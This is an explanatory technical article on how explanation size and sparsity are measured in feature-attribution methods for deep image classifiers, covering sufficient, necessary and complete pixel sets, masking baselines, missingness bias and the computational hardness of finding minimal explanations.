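# Explanation Size and Sparsity in Feature Attribution for Deep Image Classifiers

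## What an attribution map shows and what its size means

Feature attribution methods explain why an image classifier gave a picture a particular label, such as "greyhound" or "pneumonia", by marking the parts of the picture that led to that label. The marked parts may cover most of the picture or only scattered pixels in which a person would struggle to recognise anything. Explanation size is the fraction of the image that an explanation includes. It is easy to compute but also easy to misread. Researchers use it to compare classifiers, look for mistakes and judge how much of an explanation a reader can take in.

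Deep image classifiers are neural networks that label a picture through a long series of simple arithmetic operations. These operations use millions of numerical parameters, which the network learns from labelled pictures. Nobody can tell from the parameters why a given picture got its label, so researchers use methods that draw on the network's inputs and outputs, or its internal signals, to produce a visual explanation.

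### From pixels to a label

To the network, a picture is a grid of numbers. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 numbers. At the other end there is one number for each class the network knows, called a class score or logit. Logits can be any size, positive or negative, so a last step called the softmax turns them into positive numbers that add up to one. For k classes with logits z₁ to zₖ, the value for class i is

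exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ)).

The class with the highest value becomes the label, and its value is the classifier's confidence in that label. For example, if the logits for cat, dog and horse are 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the label is "cat" and the confidence is 0.67. Now suppose that hiding part of the picture raises the horse logit to 2 and leaves the other two unchanged. Confidence in "cat" drops to 0.42, even though the cat logit is still 2. A fall in confidence can therefore mean either that there is less evidence for the label or that there is more evidence for another class.

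A classifier's confidence can also differ from its chance of being right. Penso (2025) points out in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* that softmax outputs have the form of a probability distribution but don't necessarily match the true probabilities, and that networks tend to be overconfident. A classifier can also assign a label without high confidence. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* gives three examples from a network with 1,000 classes, which labels a photograph of a dog "greyhound" at 35%, one of a bowl of ramen "soup bowl" at 50%, and one of an octopus, wrongly, "eel" at 70%. An explanation of the third result has to account for "eel", because an explanation concerns what the classifier computed, whether or not the label is correct.

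Some medical classifiers don't use a softmax, because a patient can have several conditions at once. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks with 14 separate outputs, one for each possible finding on a chest X-ray. Each output gives its own probability, so the 14 probabilities need not sum to 1. The network flags a finding when its probability passes the threshold set for that finding.

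### A score for every pixel

An attribution map is an array that gives each pixel or region of an image a score for its contribution to one output of the classifier. "Saliency map" means the same thing, and "heatmap" usually refers to the map displayed in colour over the image. The maps for "cat" and "dog" on the same photograph can look quite different, since a patch of fur that raises the "cat" output may lower the "dog" output.

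Molnar's chapter divides the methods into two broad groups. Gradient-based methods calculate how the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel or in a layer inside the network. Perturbation-based methods change parts of the picture and record what happens to the output. Both produce a map of the whole image, though it is often coarser than it looks. Grad-CAM, probably the best-known method, normally takes its scores from the network's last convolutional layer, where the picture has shrunk to a small grid. In one of the chest X-ray networks of Chapagai and colleagues, that grid is 10 by 10, and software stretches its 100 scores into a smooth 320 by 320 map.

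A saliency map can show where in the image the relevant information lies but not what the network does with it, as Müller (2024) notes in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, a review of 68 user studies. A bright patch over a dog's head is compatible with the network using the ears, the texture of the fur or the outline against the grass. There is also no ground truth to check a map against. In the photograph of a greyhound sitting by a book, two of the methods in *Saliency Maps* highlight the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM highlights only the book. The Grad-CAM map can't be ruled out, however absurd it looks, because the network's confidence was only 35% and nobody knows for certain what it was responding to.

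### Masking

One way to get firmer evidence is to hide part of the image and run the classifier again. A network built for 224 by 224 pixels needs an input of that size, so pixels can't simply be removed. Masking therefore replaces the original values of chosen pixels with other values, called replacement values or the baseline.

Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, replace masked pixels with zeros. They do this after rescaling the colours for the network, so a masked pixel is not necessarily black. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) uses a blur. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, fill the masked area with a mixture of a blurred copy and a heavily distorted copy of the same picture. These are different experiments, so there is no reason to expect the same pixels to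 matter in each.

A mask can be hard or soft. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses a hard mask, so each pixel is either masked or keeps its original value. Trędowicz and colleagues use soft masks, which can take any value from 0 to 1, so a pixel can be part original and part replacement. Soft masks can be adjusted in small steps, which makes a good one much easier to find. In Trędowicz and colleagues' experiments, the final mask values were close to 0 or 1 anyway.

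### From a map to a set

An attribution map gives every pixel a score, even in an empty corner of the sky, though the score there may be tiny. The map is therefore always as large as the image. Explanation size describes a selected set of pixels, and it is the number of selected pixels divided by the total number in the image.

People often turn attribution maps into sets of pixels, and the method they use determines what the size of the set means. Müller shows the top-scoring 5% of a lighthouse photograph according to three attribution methods. The three sets lie in different places but have the same size because Müller chose 5%, so their size carries no information about the classifier. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) instead divide a heatmap into foreground and background with Otsu's method, which picks the cut-off that best separates the high scores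 from the low ones. The resulting size varies from image to image, but it depends only on how the scores are distributed. The procedure doesn't test whether the classifier could classify the image from the selected pixels alone.

Kelly and colleagues check whether the highest-scoring pixels are enough to produce the classifier's label. For a photograph of a peacock, their software first builds a map by covering many combinations of regions and recording which ones still give "peacock". It then starts from a fully masked image and restores the original pixels, highest score first, until the classifier's top label is "peacock" again. The pixels restored by then are the explanation. The software does not fix their number in advance, so the explanation's size is a measurement. Average sizes ranged from about 5% to 25% of the image across 15 classifiers. Kelly and colleagues also observe that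 popular tools such as LIME, SHAP and RISE rank pixels but do not isolate a set that is enough for the label.

Even when a set has been tested, its size depends on the test. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* uses superpixels, small patches of neighbouring pixels, and requires the visible patches to keep at least 90% of the original score while the rest is blurred. Kelly and colleagues require only the same top label, at any confidence, and report that the confidence is sometimes very low. One would expect the stricter 90% requirement to produce larger sets, but the two procedures also use different image regions and different values to replace hidden pixels, so comparing their percentages is close to meaningless.

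Sparsity is a different property, which describes the map itself. A map is sparse when its scores concentrate on few pixels. Suppose that the top 500 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, about 1% of the total, hold 90% of the attribution. The map is very sparse, but the classifier might still need a fifth of the image to give the same label. A method can also spread its scores over half the image even though a small patch would be enough to keep the label. Smoothing a map makes it less sparse without changing the classifier or which sets of pixels are enough for its label. Much confusion about "small explanations" comes from treating these two properties as one.

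If a classifier keeps its label when zeros replace all but 5% of an image's pixels, those pixels are sufficient under that condition, but the other 95% may still matter when the whole image is present. Kelly and colleagues find several such sufficient sets in a single image, sometimes with no pixels in common.

### Who needs to know

A developer may suspect that a classifier relies on the wrong part of the image. Pahde and colleagues describe skin-cancer datasets in which band-aids appear mostly beside harmless lesions, so a network can learn to treat a band-aid as evidence that a lesion is harmless. Rulers, pen marks on the skin and scanner watermarks cause similar problems. Attribution maps have revealed that medical classifiers use visible cues of this kind, but *RoentMod* (2025) notes that experts have to go through many maps by hand to spot them.

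A bright patch on a suspicious object does not prove that the network learned to rely on it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, making it a useful cue. In the second it appeared on half of each, and in the third it was absent from training. The networks from the first condition clearly relied on the watermark, because a standard accuracy measure, on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer associated with dogs. Yet all five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in all three conditions, even for networks trained without it. Whether the test picture carried a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in how much attribution fell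 on that area, while whether the watermark had been a useful cue in training explained at most 3%. The result may not extend to methods based on masking, since all five methods tested work backwards through the network from its output.

The radiologist, by contrast, receives the map ready-made beside a diagnosis. *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 46 radiologists and trainees, and 79% of the senior radiologists and 65% of the trainees named heatmaps among the things that make a model explainable. Clinicians may want heatmaps in general but still find a particular one hard to understand. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026), 33 physicians and medical students rated the heatmap 2.73 out of 5 for understandability,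 below the 3.24 they gave a diagnosis with no explanation. A plausible map can also accompany a wrong answer. In the chest X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues, false alarms usually came with maps as anatomically sensible as those of correct findings.

Both readers need someone to find out how much of the image the classifier needs, measure that amount in a way that others can compare, check that the result is not an artifact of the masking, explain why the amount is so small or so large, and decide how much of it to show people.

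### A toy classifier

Real networks are too large to follow by hand, so it helps to have one that fits on a line. Let an image consist of six regions, A to F, each either visible (1) or masked (0). The classifier computes

score = 0.6 × max(A, B) + 0.3 × C + 0.1 × D

and gives its label when the score is at least 0.5. There is only one label, so no softmax comes in. Regions E and F do not appear in the formula, and the classifier never uses them. A and B carry the same evidence twice, much as either headlight might be enough to give away a car: one of them earns the full 0.6, and the second adds nothing.

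With the whole image visible, the score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.0. Masking A leaves the score at 1.0, because B is still visible and the maximum of 0 and 1 is 1.

In the toy example, when A and B are equal, the tie in the maximum goes to A. This rule doesn't change any score, but it affects any method that traces the score back to its sources, because such a method attributes the whole 0.6 to A and nothing to B. A then has the highest attribution in the image, yet hiding it doesn't change the score. Trędowicz and colleagues give this as a general reason why a high attribution score is different from being enough for the output, since the same information may also be elsewhere in the image.

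## Choosing the question: sufficient, necessary or complete

How many of the six regions explain the toy classifier's label depends on the question being asked. One region, A, is enough to keep the label when everything else is masked. Changing the label requires masking two regions, A and B. Recovering the full score of 1.0 takes at least three. A percentage quoted as "the size of the explanation" therefore means little unless the question is also stated.

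### Keeping the label and losing it

There are two ways to test a set of pixels by masking. One is to show the classifier only the set, with replacement values everywhere else. The other is to mask the set and leave the rest of the picture visible. Call the first altered image only(S) and the second without(S), where S is the set. Then:

- S is sufficient if only(S) gets the same label as the original image.
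- S is necessary if without(S) gets a different label from the original image.
- S is complete if it is both sufficient and necessary.

The whole image is always sufficient, so the size of a sufficient set is informative only when the set contains nothing superfluous. A set is minimal if no smaller set inside it passes the same test. A minimal set need not be the smallest one in the image. If the toy classifier's threshold were 0.4 instead of 0.5, regions C and D together would score exactly 0.4 and keep the label. Neither could do so alone, so {C, D} would be a minimal sufficient set of size 2. But {A} would still be sufficient with size 1. To distinguish minimal sets from smallest ones, *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses "minimal" and "minimum", while *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) uses "subset-minimal" and "cardinally minimal".

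With the threshold back at 0.5, A alone scores 0.6 and is sufficient, and so is B. Neither is necessary, because masking one leaves the other visible. Masking both lowers the score to 0.4 and loses the label, so {A, B} is necessary. It is also sufficient, so it is the complete set. Region C appears in none of these sets, although it adds 0.3 to the score.

"Necessary" applies here to the set as a whole, since the classifier can do without either member of {A, B} as long as it has the other. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) shows how the definition of necessity affects the size of an explanation, using an election in which three people vote for a candidate who needs only one vote. Halpern's definition of explanation has a sufficiency clause and a necessity clause, but the necessity clause requires only that some part of the explanation belong to a larger set whose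 change would alter the result. Each vote therefore counts as an explanation by itself. An earlier adaptation by Mothilal and colleagues has a stricter necessity clause, under which the only explanation is all three votes together. The paper gives a similar example of a picture of a cat, where the ears and nose might be enough for the label, or the tail and hind paws, or the front paws and fur. The picture has three short explanations under Halpern's definition and one long one under the stricter definition.

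### How much confidence to keep

A set of pixels can be sufficient for an image's label even if the classifier's confidence in that label is very low. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) show a photograph that a ResNet50 labels "washbasin" with 60% confidence. A very small set of its pixels is sufficient for the same label, but with 4% confidence.

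They therefore add a confidence requirement. The confidence on only(S) must be at least δ times the original confidence, where δ is between 0 and 1. If δ is 0, only the label matters, and if δ is 0.9, the set must preserve at least 90% of the original confidence. The strictest version requires exactly the original confidence. For complete sets, the written definition also applies the threshold to the confidence in the new label that without(S) receives, but the published algorithm checks only the confidence on only(S).

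The toy classifier has a score instead of a confidence, but the same requirements apply:

| Requirement | Smallest set | Score with only this set visible | Score with this set masked | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient, label only | {A} or {B} | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1 of 6 |
| Sufficient, 90% of the score | {A, C} or {B, C} | 0.9 | 0.7 | 2 of 6 |
| Sufficient, original score | {A, C, D} or {B, C, D} | 1.0 | 0.6 | 3 of 6 |
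| Necessary | {A, B} | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2 of 6 |
| Complete, label only | {A, B} | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2 of 6 |
| Complete, original score | {A, B, C, D} | 1.0 | 0 | 4 of 6 |

For the same classifier and image, the explanation's size ranges from 17% to 67% of the image depending on the question. Two of the questions have different answers of the same size. {A, C} and {A, B} each contain two regions, but masking {A, C} does not change the label.

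### Complete sets in real photographs

Kelly and Chockler measured these sets on the networks ResNet50, MobileNet and Swin_t. They used about 4,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and two other datasets, PascalVOC and ECSSD, the latter made up of complex scenes. They set masked pixels to zero. As in the peacock example, the procedure restores pixels to a fully masked image in order of rank, but it also masks each of those pixels in a copy of the original. The set is complete when the network gives the restored image the right label with enough confidence and no longer gives that label to the copy.

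The ranking came from ReX (the tool used for the peacock), LIME or Grad-CAM. Sufficient sets averaged 2,173 pixels, about 4% of the image, with ReX rankings and about 14% with LIME rankings. With Grad-CAM, their size depended heavily on the network: about 2,560 pixels on ResNet50 and 30,465 on Swin_t, or about 60% of a 224 by 224 image. The differences were small for complete sets at the original confidence, which averaged 53% of the image with ReX, 54% with LIME and 59% with Grad-CAM.

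Changing the question multiplied the explanation size by about thirteen, with the same networks, photographs, replacement value and ReX ranking. Sizes also varied widely around the averages. The standard deviation for ReX's complete sets was about 14,250 pixels, or 28% of the image, and the complete set for the washbasin covered 82%.

Much of that 82% consists of what Kelly and Chockler call adjustment pixels, which must be added to a complete set to bring the confidence to its original value. In the washbasin picture, the complete set already gives "washbasin" at 76%, above the original 60%, so the adjustment pixels have to lower the confidence. They do, even though the network also labels them "washbasin" on their own. If the complete set gives less than the original confidence, the procedure adds the highest-ranked remaining pixels instead.

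An exact match may not deserve this much weight. The procedure adds pixels in a fixed order until the confidence matches the original to four decimal places, so the final size depends partly on where in that order the two values happen to meet. The 53% figure is a fair indication that large parts of a picture affect the confidence, but it doesn't measure how much evidence the networks need for their labels.

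Masking the complete set also shows which label the network predicts instead. For the washbasin, it predicted "toilet seat". For a colobus monkey, whose complete set covered the muzzle, it predicted "guenon", another monkey. The network had used the masked pixels to tell which kind of monkey it was, but the rest of the picture was enough to tell that it was a monkey. A map of the "colobus" score alone would not show this.

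### Four meanings of "complete"

So far, "complete" has described a pixel set that is both sufficient and necessary. The word has at least three other meanings in work on explanations, and a method can be complete in one sense but not in another.

An attribution map has sum-to-output completeness if its scores add up to the output on the image minus the output on the baseline. The toy map that credits A with the whole 0.6 meets this condition, because the scores for A (0.6), C (0.3) and D (0.1) add up to the full score of 1.0 and the fully masked image scores 0. Yet the map leaves out B, which belongs to the complete pixel set. Kelly and Chockler took their exact-confidence requirement from a related idea of Srinivas and Fleuret, who call a map complete if one can recover the classifier's output from the map and the image together.

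In the proof sense, completeness is a property of a method and is paired with soundness. A method is complete if it can produce a supporting mask for every label to which the classifier assigns high probability, and sound if it cannot produce one for any other label.

Completeness for the user is how much of the system's reasoning an explanation includes. A user who sees only {A} has a correct sufficient set, but may well conclude that covering A would change the label. An explanation that also includes B is longer but more complete in this sense.

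Logicians also use the term "complete reason". Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, use it for a formula that captures why a classifier with yes-or-no inputs and outputs made its decision. For the toy classifier, the formula is "A or B is visible". Both minimal sufficient sets and the necessary set follow from it.

### When extra pixels change the label

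A classifier is monotonic if a sufficient set stays sufficient when more of the original picture is restored. The toy classifier is monotonic because no visible region ever lowers its score, but real image classifiers are not. Kelly and Chockler show a photograph that ResNet50 labels "ladybug" at 46%. A small set of its pixels is sufficient for "ladybug", but adding a few more pixels from the same photograph changes the label to "eft", a young newt. The paper gives the number of added pixels as 10 in a caption and 20 in the text, either of which is a tiny fraction of the image.

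A small change makes the toy classifier behave like this too. Let region F count against the label:

score = 0.6 × max(A, B) + 0.3 × C + 0.1 × D − 0.2 × F.

The whole image now scores 0.8 and keeps its label. A alone still scores 0.6 and is sufficient, but A and F together score 0.4 and lose the label. F is also an adjustment region, because regions A to D together score 1.0 and F is needed to bring the score back to 0.8. The complete set at the original score therefore has five regions, including F, which is evidence against the label.

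For a monotonic classifier, every sufficient set shares at least one pixel with every necessary set. If they shared none, masking the necessary set would leave the sufficient set visible, and the image would have to both lose and keep its label. Without monotonicity, the two sets can have no pixels in common. In the altered toy classifier, masking C and D leaves A, B, E and F visible with a score of 0.4, so {C, D} is necessary, yet it doesn't overlap with the sufficient set {A}. An auditor who knows only one of these sets could miss every region in the other.

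### One replacement value or every possible value

All the sets so far depend on a particular replacement value. Researchers who come to explanation from formal logic usually want a stronger guarantee. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of pixels that fixes the label whatever values the other pixels take:

label(S as in the original, all other pixels set to z) = original label, for every allowed z.

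A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of pixels for which some choice of new values changes the label while the rest of the image stays the same. It resembles a necessary set, except that one may search for the most damaging values instead of using a fixed replacement. Authors don't always distinguish the two terms. The first version of Kelly and Chockler's paper was called *Causal Identification of Sufficient, Contrastive and Complete Feature Sets in Image Classification*, and the later title replaced "Contrastive" with "Necessary".

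In the altered toy classifier, {A} is sufficient when zeros replace everything else, but it is not abductive, because F might be visible. The set {A, C} is abductive, and its worst case, with B and D masked and F visible, scores 0.7. The stronger guarantee therefore requires one more region. In general, a set that works for every allowed value also works for the particular replacement value, provided that value is allowed. It therefore contains a minimal sufficient set for that value, which may be the whole set, so the smallest abductive set is never smaller than the smallest sufficient one. Kelly and Chockler state the reverse relation, with the every-value set inside a one-value set, but {A, C} is a counterexample, since no minimal sufficient set of the altered classifier contains it.

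For photographs, every-value sufficiency can require a much larger set of pixels, because the pixels outside the set may take any values and so could depict a more prominent object than the one in the set. Bassan, Huang and Katz report a common criticism that guarantees over all possible inputs lead to excessively large or uninformative explanations. In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024) reject every-value sufficiency for images because it gives much less intuitive results.

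Most work on neural networks therefore restricts the allowed values to a small range around the original ones. Even then, the explanations can be large. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) let each free pixel of a handwritten digit change by at most 0.25 and call the resulting explanation "too large to be meaningful". It is this large partly because the standard procedure, to be safe, includes any pixel on which the software proving the guarantee runs out of time. De Palma and colleagues instead separate pixels for which they found a label-changing example from pixels on which the software was inconclusive. In their digit, the first group covered only a small part of the image.

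A narrow range can also reverse the expected order of sizes. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) trained networks to output a small sufficient set along with each label. On handwritten digits, the sets averaged 1.4% of the image when trained to withstand any change of up to 0.12 in each of the other pixels, and 23.7% when the other pixels were set to zero. This is consistent with the argument above because the allowed range did not include the replacement value. A change of 0.12 leaves the pen strokes visible, while zeros erase them, so withstanding every allowed change was a much milder test. The sizes also come from separately trained networks. A third version filled the other pixels with random values and required the label to hold only with high probability. Its sets averaged 0.65%.

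The two kinds of guarantee differ most for labels of absence. If a brain-scan classifier answers "no tumour" even when the scan is fully masked, the empty set is sufficient under the one-value definition, and the explanation has size zero. Chockler and Halpern argue that a convincing explanation of "no tumour" has to include pixels from all the most likely tumour sites, with values that rule out a tumour there. As a shortcut when the minimum tumour size is known, they suggest a net of tumour-free pixels spaced too closely for a tumour to fit between them.

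### How hard the exact answer is to find

A 224 by 224 image has 2 to the power of 50,176 subsets of pixels, too many to test. According to the theoretical results, no shortcut is likely to work in every case. These results involve several complexity classes, mostly because they address different tasks.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a "yes" answer can be checked quickly given the right evidence, and co-NP is the class in which a "no" answer can. A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as hard as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Nobody knows a fast general method for solving NP-complete or co-NP-complete problems.

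Chockler and colleagues prove that checking whether a given set is minimal sufficient, for one replacement value, is co-NP-complete. A single smaller subset that keeps the label disproves minimality, and one run of the classifier can confirm that it does. Proving minimality may require ruling out every smaller subset, and a set of 2,173 pixels has 2^2,173 subsets. Testing the removal of one pixel at a time is not enough, because without monotonicity the label can change when one pixel is removed and return when a second is removed as well.

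Kelly and colleagues, in their comparison of 15 classifiers, give a different complexity class for the same kind of explanation, DP-complete, based on a result for an older, more general definition of cause. DP contains problems that combine an NP condition with a co-NP condition. Chockler and colleagues point out that the lower class, co-NP, is the right one here, because the proof for the general definition needs variables that influence one another, and masking one pixel does not change the value of another. Kelly and Chockler extend co-NP-completeness to necessary and complete sets, and to sets that must work for many replacement values. The proof for the latter assumes that one can check all the values quickly, which is doubtful when there are exponentially many.

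*Finding* the smallest set is a different task from checking a given one. Bassan, Eliav and Gur prove three results for networks built from a common type of unit, the ReLU:

| The smallest set that keeps the label for | Complexity |
|---|---|
| one replacement value | NP-complete |
| random values, with a given probability | NP^PP-hard |
| every value in a range | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

The last two classes are widely believed to be harder than NP. When the values are random, testing even one candidate set involves something like counting all the fillings that keep the label. When the label must hold for every value in a range, one has to find a set and then show that no filling changes the label. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that this second step is NP-hard in general, even for a single given set. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*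 (Bharti, Yi and Sulam, 2024) likewise describes its versions of the sufficient, necessary and combined problems as NP-hard, and solves relaxed versions instead.

Checking a set would be much easier if the classifier were monotone, meaning that visible content never counted against a label. The fully masked background would then be the worst case, and one run of the classifier would show whether the set works for every masking. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) uses this shortcut for human-readable concepts, such as "harbour" in a picture of a ship, with some experimental support for the assumption. The ladybug example shows that the assumption does not hold for pixels.

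Boumazouza and colleagues save work differently, by calculating guaranteed bounds on the network's output and removing many pixels from the explanation at once. They have to consider the pixels jointly, because two pixels may each be dispensable alone but matter together, as A and B do in the toy classifier. The bounds are cautious, so the guarantee holds but the explanation may be larger than necessary. They used this method to explain a ResNet's predictions on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, where exact methods are too slow.

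Hardness results describe the worst case, and practical tools can still be fast. Kelly and Chockler's procedure takes about six seconds per image on ResNet50, but it does not guarantee that its explanations are minimal. Bassan, Eliav and Gur show that even a rough approximation of the smallest size is hard to guarantee, so a reported size is normally an upper bound on the smallest. The 4% average shows that sufficient sets of that size exist in those photographs when zeros replace everything else, but smaller ones may exist too. LIME's 14% is a looser upper bound for the same networks, so the gap reflects the quality of the rankings and does not measure how much of the image the networks need.

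## Choosing what replaces the removed pixels

Kelly and Chockler's 4% result depends partly on their choice to replace masked pixels with zeros. A convolutional network such as ResNet50 slides small filters across the picture. Each filter multiplies a block of neighbouring values by learned weights and adds up the products, so every position must have a number. Every number is also a colour, so no value can mark a pixel as missing.

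In the toy classifier, the choice of replacement can change the explanation size even though the whole image scores 1.0 in every case. With zeros, A alone is sufficient and the size is 1 of 6. If a mild blur instead leaves half the evidence in each masked region, the fully masked image scores 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.5, which is enough for the label, and the size drops to 0. If the replacement is zeros but each masked region also creates an artifact that lowers the score by 0.05, A alone scores 0.6 − 5 × 0.05 = 0.35, and the smallest sufficient sets, such as {A, C}, have two regions.

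*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) concludes that no baseline is theoretically justified as truly uninformative, and that all are compromises.

### Flat colours

Most tools fill the masked area with a single colour, which is fast and easy to repeat and adds no new shapes. However, two papers that both report "zero masking" may have used different colours. Software for ImageNet networks usually subtracts the dataset's average colour from every pixel, so a zero inserted before that step is black, while a zero inserted after it is the average colour, a medium grey.

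The usual argument for replacing removed pixels with zero is that zero has no effect on a simple model, because any weight times zero is zero. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, point out that the choice is still arbitrary if the model adds constants or if only part of the image is masked. A flat patch also has edges and corners that the model's filters respond to. Filling the patch with the dataset mean avoids extreme brightness but leaves the same edges.

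Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, show the effect of grey fill on a photograph of a freight car. The classifier gave "freight car" a probability of 0.832. A grey patch over part of the car lowered it to 0.391. Greying out irregular pieces of the background lowered it to 0.003, although the car was still visible. With this fill, a sufficient set would have to include a good deal of the background to recover the label.

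A uniform fill can also make a set too small. Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025) found in *Activation-Deactivation* that classifiers give every class almost the same probability on solid-colour images. A few pixels that slightly favour one class are then enough to make it the top prediction. This probably helps explain how a tiny part of the washbasin photograph could keep its label at 4% confidence.

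### Blur, borrowed content and generated content

Blur avoids hard edges and keeps the picture's general layout, but it also leaves information that the classifier can use. Agarwal and Nguyen cut the bird out of 1,000 bird photographs and filled the hole in four ways. A classifier that had recognised 92.3% of the originals still gave the right label to 26.4% of the photographs with a blurred bird, 13.3% with a grey one, 8.9% with generated background and 4.4% with random noise. Some of these correct answers may have come from the surroundings or the outline of the hole, but those were much the same for all four fills. In a separate test on 2,000 images, blurring the entire picture left an average confidence of 0.32 in the original class, where chance would be about 0.001. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* requires a sufficient set to preserve 90%, some of which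 may therefore come from the blurred patches around the set.

Removed pixels can be replaced with content from another photograph, which has natural colours and textures. Kelly and Chockler's definitions allow this because they let the replacement differ from pixel to pixel. But the other photograph also contains evidence for its own label. Chanchal and colleagues pasted sufficient sets onto 100 images of other classes. Their own method required sets to preserve 90% of the original confidence, yet even these sets kept the label on only about 20% of the backgrounds. The test is demanding, and its result depends on which photographs are chosen.

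Generative infilling uses a second neural network to fill the gap with plausible content. It works well for testing necessity, where the network removes an object by continuing the background. Agarwal and Nguyen found it much less suitable for testing sufficiency, where the network must generate almost the whole scene around a small remnant. Given only a bird, their infilling network added feathers and beaks to the background. Infilling can also restore what the mask removed. When a patch covered part of the freight car, the network completed the car. A fragment may then look sufficient because the network rebuilt the rest. Newer generators may produce better backgrounds, but Chanchal and colleagues object that any generator adds another black box to the explanation.

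### The three-part composite of SEAMS

In SEAMS, the method of Trędowicz and colleagues, the fill is a mixture of a blurred copy of the picture and a distorted one. The software rotates, flips, swirls, recolours and partly blanks out the distorted copy, with new random settings at every step of the search for a mask. The image that goes into the classifier is

x̃ = M · x + D · x_dist + B · x_blur, with D = min(1 − M, α) and B = 1 − M − D.

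Here x is the original picture, x_dist the distorted copy and x_blur the blurred copy. M (the soft mask), D and B are their respective shares at each pixel, and they add up to 1. α limits both how much of the image the mask may keep and the share of the distorted copy. At α's starting value of 0.25, a fully masked pixel is one quarter distorted copy and three quarters blurred copy.

The blur preserves the scene's layout and avoids the artefacts of large blank areas. The distorted copy is meant to stop the mask from relying on the faint colours and textures that survive blurring. Neither requires a collection of other images. But the search lowers α to make the mask small, which also reduces the distorted copy's share of the fill, so this safeguard is weakest for the smallest masks. For one vision transformer, the average final budget was 0.017, at which a masked pixel is about 98% blur.

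Trędowicz and colleagues tested how far their masks depend on the fill. They kept each mask fixed, filled the rest of the picture with either plain grey or blur, and recorded the confidence in the original class:

| Image | Grey fill | Blur fill |
|---|---|---|
| Coucal (a bird) | 0.261 | 1.000 |
| Spaniel | 0.341 | 0.932 |
| Carousel | 0.967 | 0.968 |
| Average of 10 images | 0.682 | 0.934 |

At a required confidence of 0.9, the coucal's mask is sufficient with blur but far from sufficient with grey, while the carousel's mask is sufficient with both. The comparison is a little unfair to grey, because the search produced the masks for a mostly blurred background. A search with grey fill might have found equally small masks in other places. Trędowicz and colleagues therefore describe their masks as sufficient together with the composite, and the results support this description.

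### Missingness bias

Classifiers learn from ordinary pictures, and a picture with pieces blanked out is unlike any of them. The output may then change because of the mask itself, even if the hidden pixels carried no evidence. Jain and colleagues call this effect missingness bias.

In a test on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, blacking out more squares of 16 by 16 pixels increasingly biased a ResNet-50 towards a few labels that suit a chequered pattern, such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle". Its label often changed even when the least conspicuous squares were removed first. Once a quarter of the image was black, the new labels were largely unrelated to the picture. Filling the squares with the dataset mean or random colours gave similar results, while blurring them reduced the bias but did not remove it.

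The bias can make a sufficient set too large or too small. If the mask biases the classifier towards another label, the set must contain extra pixels to outweigh it, some of which may carry no evidence. In the toy classifier, when each masked region lowers the score by 0.05, {A, B, E, F} scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 and is a minimal sufficient set, although the classifier never uses E or F. They are included only because uncovering them reduces the masked area. If the mask biases the classifier towards the original label, the set comes out too small. For example, a photograph of an actual crossword puzzle would probably need very few original pixels when black squares replace the others.

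*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a two-class brain-scan classifier that leaned towards "healthy" when black patches masked areas away from the tumour, with the tumour still visible. This bias would make a sufficient set for "tumour" too large and one for "healthy" too small, so a comparison of their sizes would reflect the black patches more than the evidence.

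The choice of colour also affects which regions a method selects. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on a ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours and compared the top-ranked regions for all 28 pairs of colours. The regions matched hardly more than randomly chosen ones would.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A vision transformer first cuts the picture into patches, usually 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a list of numbers called a token, which also records the patch's position. The later layers accept any number of tokens, so an attribution method can drop the tokens of the masked patches and run the network on the rest, with no replacement value.

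When Jain and colleagues dropped patches from the transformer's input, it often kept its label even after losing large parts of the image, and when the label changed, the new one was usually related to the old. Blacking out the patches caused more bias than dropping them, but still less than in the ResNet. Dropping patches limits resolution, because each patch must be kept or removed whole. A 224 by 224 image has 196 patches, so any nonempty set of patches covers at least about 0.5% of the image.

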